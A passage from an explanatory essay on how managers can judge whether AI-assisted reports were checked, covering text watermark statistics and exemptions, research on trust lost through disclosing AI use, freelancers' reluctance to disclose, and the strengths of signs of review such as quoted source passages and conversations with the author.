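If 60% of the tokens in a 200-token text are favored, it has 120 favored tokens instead of the 100 expected by chance, an excess of 2.8 standard deviations. Roughly one human text in 350 would show an excess that large by chance. At the same rate, the analyst's report of about 13,000 tokens would contain 7,800 favored tokens instead of 6,500, an excess of nearly 23 standard deviations, which chance will not produce. If somebody rewords half of each text, the excess falls to 1.4 standard deviations in the short text, which is weak evidence, and to 11 in the long one, which is still conclusive.

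Anthropic signed the code and began watermarking Claude's output worldwide, not only in Europe, in August (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*). Some people feared that watermarking text by favoring certain words would make the writing worse, but experts have rejected that claim, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

The manager may still be unable to use the marks. The code requires companies to offer a free detection tool. But because a weak result could mislead the public, they may limit the part that reads watermarks in plain text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and researchers. Each company's tool also recognizes mainly that company's own marks. Companies that signed the code have until 2 February 2027 to make it easier to find the right tool or to query several at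 once.

Some machine text will carry no mark. Reed Smith lists AI translations, source code and short outputs among the exemptions. A company's internal AI system can also be exempt if its output is not meant to leave the organization, the system runs in a controlled environment, and there are safeguards against misuse. If the analyst used such a system, the report could lawfully be unmarked.

The AI company adds the mark while the model is writing, before anyone could have reviewed the text, so even a perfect mark would be the same on a report whose sixty sources the analyst had opened and on one the analyst had never read. A mark can usefully prompt the manager to ask what the analyst checked, but its absence should not reassure anyone, since a person could have retyped the text or invented the figure unaided.

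### What people lose by admitting AI use

A simpler approach is to ask senders, but people who admit to using AI pay for it. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people, by Verdict's count. They asked people how far they trusted someone who had disclosed using AI and compared the answers with trust in someone who had not. University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* gives three of the results:

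- Students trusted a professor 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading.
- Investors trusted a firm 18% less when its advertisements disclosed AI use.
- Clients trusted graphic designers 20% less after they disclosed it.

Trust fell whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell. It also fell when the disclosure said that a person had reviewed the output, so honest senders may not be able to repair the damage by adding "reviewed by a human".

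If undisclosed AI work gets less checking on average, people who learn that a text was made this way have reason to trust it less. But part of this distrust is unrelated to quality. Naito cites experiments in which people judged the same content less accurate when it was labeled AI-generated, whether or not it was true and whether a person or an AI had written it.

Disclosing AI use can also make the sender seem less competent, according to Choudhuri and colleagues, who studied Microsoft employees and cite a 2025 paper by Reif, Larrick and Soll. An analyst hoping for promotion may worry more about that than about whether readers trust a single report.

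*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested news articles with no disclosure of AI use, a one-line disclosure or a detailed account of how AI had been used. Trust scores and subscriptions fell only with the detailed account, though about two thirds of participants preferred it. Readers checked the article's sources more often after either disclosure, and most often after the detailed one. The experiment had only 40 participants, so the pattern needs repeating.

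### Why senders stay silent

Silence is risky too, because Schilke and Reimann found that people lose even more trust when somebody else reveals their AI use. A sender who cares only about trust would therefore disclose if:

chance of exposure × trust lost on exposure > trust lost by disclosing

If senders lose twice as much trust when their AI use is exposed as when they disclose it, they lose less on average by staying silent whenever the chance of exposure is below one half. Better detectors and watermarks would raise that chance, but they would detect only AI use, so checking the text would not reduce a sender's risk of exposure.

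*Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (Hwang, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 41 freelancers and surveys of another 100 freelancers and 145 clients. Sixteen of the interviewees disclosed AI use only if a client asked, while five disclosed it from the start. In the surveys, 25.9% of clients expected freelancers to volunteer their AI use, but only 8.6% of freelancers said they would.

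Most freelancers found AI use so ordinary that raising it felt awkward, like telling a manager which program they used for email. They were not hiding it out of fear. Many also assumed that clients already knew, and 63.5% believed that clients could usually recognize AI use just by looking at the work. But clients rated their own confidence in this at 3.11 on a five-point scale, barely above the middle, and the freelance platforms offered no detection tools. One freelancer treated a client's failure to object as "a silent 'yes'", though the client may not have noticed.

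The misunderstanding may be hurting both sides, since 78% of clients allowed AI use but only 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to use it. The difference was not quite statistically significant, but some freelancers are probably not disclosing AI use that their clients would accept.

Hwang and colleagues then showed the clients' real AI policies to 100 more freelancers, who were more willing to disclose AI use under policies that encouraged it. When a policy banned AI, clients expected anyone who broke the ban to say so, but freelancers often thought that admitting it would only confirm their misconduct. The freelancers were only saying what they would do, but their answers suggest that an employer who bans AI will learn less about how staff produce their work.

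Clients also wrote vague policies, such as telling people to use AI "with common sense". Hwang and colleagues recommend matching disclosure to the amount of AI use, with no notice for proofreading and a summary of the process for substantial drafting. They would have the sender identify the AI-assisted sections and describe how a person reviewed them. The description of the review is more useful to a recipient but harder to verify. Naito argues that if nobody can verify disclosures at scale, reviewers still have to treat every submission as possibly machine-written.

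### Ways to show that somebody checked

A good sign of review is easy to produce for someone who did the work and difficult for someone who did not. An assurance such as "carefully reviewed" is worthless as a sign because anyone can write it in a few seconds. Five other signs are better, to varying degrees. The times below assume the analyst's report with its sixty footnotes.

| Sign | What it proves | Extra time | How a careless sender can fake it |
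|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of what the sender did and did not check | That the sender made a specific claim, which a recipient can test | A few minutes | Lie |
| Link and quoted passage for each claim | That the source exists and contains those words | About an hour for someone who has already opened the sources | Have a model collect the passages and leave them unread |
| Named reviewer | Who accepted responsibility | A minute | Sign without reading |
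| Edit history | When the text changed, and under whose account | None for the sender, perhaps half an hour for the recipient | Make edits without opening a source |
| Conversation with the author | What the author understands | Ten minutes each | Rehearse the likely questions |

**A statement of what was checked** is more useful to a recipient than a general disclosure because the recipient can test it. If the analyst had claimed to have opened the first forty sources, a single search for the survey in footnote 14 would prove the claim false, and a specific lie is harder to excuse than a vague assurance. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest sending a short summary with a document that says who is accountable, what AI contributed, what was checked and by whom, what remains unresolved and what the recipient should do. They would let AI draft the summary from the record of the work and have the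 sender confirm and complete it. That would save time, but a sender who approves a report without reading it may approve the summary in the same way, so the sender should write at least the sentence about checking.

**Links with quoted passages** help most with factual claims. A sender who has the source open needs perhaps a minute to copy the relevant sentence. The manager can then compare the claim with the passage in about a minute, instead of spending five minutes finding the source and the right page. In twenty minutes the manager could check twenty of the sixty footnotes. If five of the sixty were false, that sample would have an 88% chance of including at least one. Software can also test whether the quoted words appear on the linked pages, although paywalls and badly scanned documents will cause some false alarms.

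The requirement to supply the supporting passage would have helped in *Leiske v. Kidd*, where the lawyers removed the quotation marks from an invented sentence but kept its claim about the law. They would have had to look for that passage in a decision that does not contain it.

A model with web access can collect real passages without anyone reading them, so the links do not prove that a person checked the report. The manager may not mind, since the links make the claims easy to test whoever assembled the evidence. But passages may still be taken out of context, and the report may leave things out. For example, a quotation from a survey of Canadian firms may match the page exactly and still not support a claim about Europe. The analyst's ranking of the competitors is a judgment, so there is no passage to quote for it.

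**A named reviewer** gives the recipient someone to question, and a recipient who recognizes the name may be able to tell whether the reviewer knows the subject. The name doesn't show how long that person spent checking. Naito borrows the researcher Elish's phrase "moral crumple zone" for people whom an organization places in an automated process to take the blame, though they have no real control over the process. A manager who must sign twelve reports a month and has time to check only a few footnotes in each is close to that position. Recording the reviewer's hours and the sources they opened would make the name more informative, though a reviewer can also invent those.

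**An edit history**, the record of successive changes kept by a word processor or code repository, is better evidence of writing than of checking. Someone who opened all sixty of a report's sources and found nothing wrong would leave the same history as if nobody had reviewed it, while someone who spent an hour polishing sentences would leave many changes. In work cited by Choudhuri and colleagues, Imteyaz and colleagues conclude that judgments nobody stated or witnessed cannot be reliably recovered from a log of what a system did. Histories also expose abandoned drafts and private comments, and staff may reasonably feel watched. They are most useful in a dispute, for example to show that a chatbot shortened a passage after the last review.

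**A conversation with the author** tests whether the author understands the text, which none of the written signs can do. The manager might ask why the report ranks one competitor first, what evidence would change that, and where the figure in footnote 14 came from. Talking for ten minutes about each of twelve reports takes the manager two hours a month, while reading them all and opening every source takes 68. A live conversation is harder to fake than a recording such as STOC's author videos. Emailed questions are a weaker test than either, because the author can paste them into a chatbot.

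The conversation can also mislead the manager. A nervous colleague, or one working in a second language, may explain a well-checked report badly. A confident analyst may know the market well enough to defend the ranking without having opened the survey. The manager should therefore ask about particular sources as well as the argument.

For an ordinary internal report, the quickest useful way to show checking is to state specifically what was checked and quote the source passages for the few figures that someone will act on. Copying six passages takes the analyst about six minutes. The manager can then test the statement by opening two of the sources the analyst claims to have checked, which takes five minutes each.

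Repeating that small test gives a manager a reason for trust that does not depend on how the prose sounds. Suppose an analyst claims every month to have checked all the sources, but a third of them do not support the text. Checking two random sources each month would expose the problem 56% of the time in the first month and 91% of the time within three months. A careful analyst would pass month after month and build a reputation for checking. A court or a journal that receives a single document from a stranger has no such record, so it has more reason to demand the supporting passages at the outset.
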